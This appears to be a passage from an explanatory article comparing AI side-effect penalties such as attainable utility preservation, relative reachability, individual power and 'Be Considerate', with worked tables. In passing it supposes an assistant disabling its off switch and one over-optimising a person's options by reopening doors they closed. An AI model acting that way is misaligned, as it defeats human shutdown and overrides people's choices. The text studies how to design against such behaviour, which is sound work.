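Heitzig and Potham's measure differs from both attainable utility preservation (AUP) and relative reachability in using a model of the person instead of the best possible policy. They also point out that its scale from 0 to 1 stops a goal with an enormous reward from dominating the total. In AUP, an auxiliary reward a thousand times larger than the others could dominate the penalty.

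### One action under different scores

Suppose a person has three possible goals, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. An assistant could rearrange a room, changing these to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, or open a door, changing them to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. The table applies the scores to the person's abilities, with doing nothing as the baseline:

| | Rearrange the room | Open the door |
|---|---|---|
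| Mean success probability | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.7 |
| Attainable-utility penalty | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss-only penalty | 0.1 | 0 |
| Individual power, exponent 2 | 0.10 → 0.01 bits | 0.10 → 0.63 bits |

Rearranging the room lowers one probability by 0.3 and raises another by 0.3. The mean probability doesn't change, but the average absolute change is $(0.3+0.3+0)/3 = 0.2$, and the average loss is 0.1. Individual power falls from $\log_2 1.07$ to $\log_2 1.01$ because an exponent of 2 gives more weight to the more reliable goal.

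This example uses the averaged penalty from Krakovna and colleagues' paper. Turner and colleagues' version divides the total change by the total ability under inaction, which gives $0.6/1.5 = 0.4$ for both actions.

If the assistant later put the furniture back, individual power would return to 0.10 bits. But with the stepwise baseline, the assistant would incur both penalties again, because they measure each change regardless of whether the final arrangement is better.

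Opening the door makes no goal harder to reach, yet it incurs the same attainable-utility penalty as rearranging the room, because that penalty also counts gains. At Turner and colleagues' default weight, the assistant would need a reward of more than 0.27 from its main task to open the door. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can hinder useful changes.

Stopping the robot from disabling its off switch is a weaker reason to penalise gains when the score measures a person's abilities. If "the robot is off" is one of the person's possible goals, disabling the switch makes that goal harder to reach, so a penalty on losses alone would count it. The designer could then leave gains unpenalised.

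Even a loss-only penalty gives the assistant no reason to open the door, because doing nothing incurs no greater penalty. The assistant needs a separate reward for helping. If that reward is the person's individual power, the assistant may keep opening doors that the person closed for warmth or privacy, as long as each one makes another goal easier to reach. An assistant minimising a loss-only penalty can stop once the penalty is zero, whereas one maximising this reward stops only when it can't increase the reward any further.

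Krakovna and colleagues raise a similar concern about empowerment. An agent that maximised it would avoid irreversible damage, but might also stop a customer from eating their sushi. Penalising a fall in total empowerment wouldn't fully solve this, because a new option can offset the loss of an old one. Suppose a person can reach rooms A, B and C, and an assistant replaces access to C with access to D. The end-state count stays at 3 and empowerment at 1.58 bits, but undiscounted relative reachability over the four rooms gives a penalty of 0.25. A designer who maximises a total should therefore also record losses on each goal.

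### Considering other people and future tasks

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) rewards an agent for its effect on others. The agent finishes its task, and then others act in the resulting world. The agent doesn't need to know who they are, but the designer has to supply a set of possible value functions and a probability for each. A value function gives the return someone could expect from each state.

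When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives an extra reward based on these values. The paper offers several versions, including:

- the average value, $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$
- the lowest value, $\min_V V(s')$
- a capped average, $\sum_V P(V)\min\bigl(V(s'),V(s_0)\bigr)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state

A weight called a caring coefficient sets how much this reward counts relative to the agent's own. In grid-world experiments, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues varied these weights and produced behaviour ranging from self-centred to selfless.

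The three versions also give different results in the earlier example, if the goals are equally likely and their success probabilities serve as values:

| | Before | Rearrange the room | Open the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lowest value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Capped average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The capped average equals the starting average minus the average loss. It therefore works like relative reachability's loss-only penalty, but it uses other people's values and takes the starting state as the baseline. It discourages rearranging the room but does not reward opening the door. The average and the lowest value both reward opening the door, but neither discourages rearranging the room.

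Giving the extra reward only at the end could encourage the agent not to finish, if finishing would bring a large negative value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that, without discounting, this can't happen if the agent's task reward is negative at every step and some policy always finishes. They also propose a version for people and agents who act at the same time, which counts the other person's reward during the task. This gives the agent a reason to return a tool that someone else is waiting for, rather than carry it around long after it has finished using it.

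*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) focuses on what an agent may need to do later, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that it considers only the agent's own future abilities. A cleaning robot could therefore stay able to do all its future chores while making it harder for someone to cook dinner. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), which presents another method that takes other agents into account, suggests that such methods would probably complement general penalties for side effects. For instance, a designer could reward the robot for helping the cook and still penalise it for breaking things that neither of them currently needs.

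Random auxiliary rewards have also worked outside the smallest grids. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of larger grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects when AUP preserved its ability to pursue just one randomly generated reward. The experiment measured the agent's own abilities, so an assistant might need a different number of random goals to protect a person's abilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents the success of random rewards as surprising, since they contain no information about the correct reward.

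Designers still have to choose the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the system runs, using conformal methods, which set thresholds from past errors. It also replaces AUP's values with arbitrary scoring functions, so in principle a designer could use a measure of a person's abilities. The method provides a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but the designer has to decide which outcomes count as undesirable.
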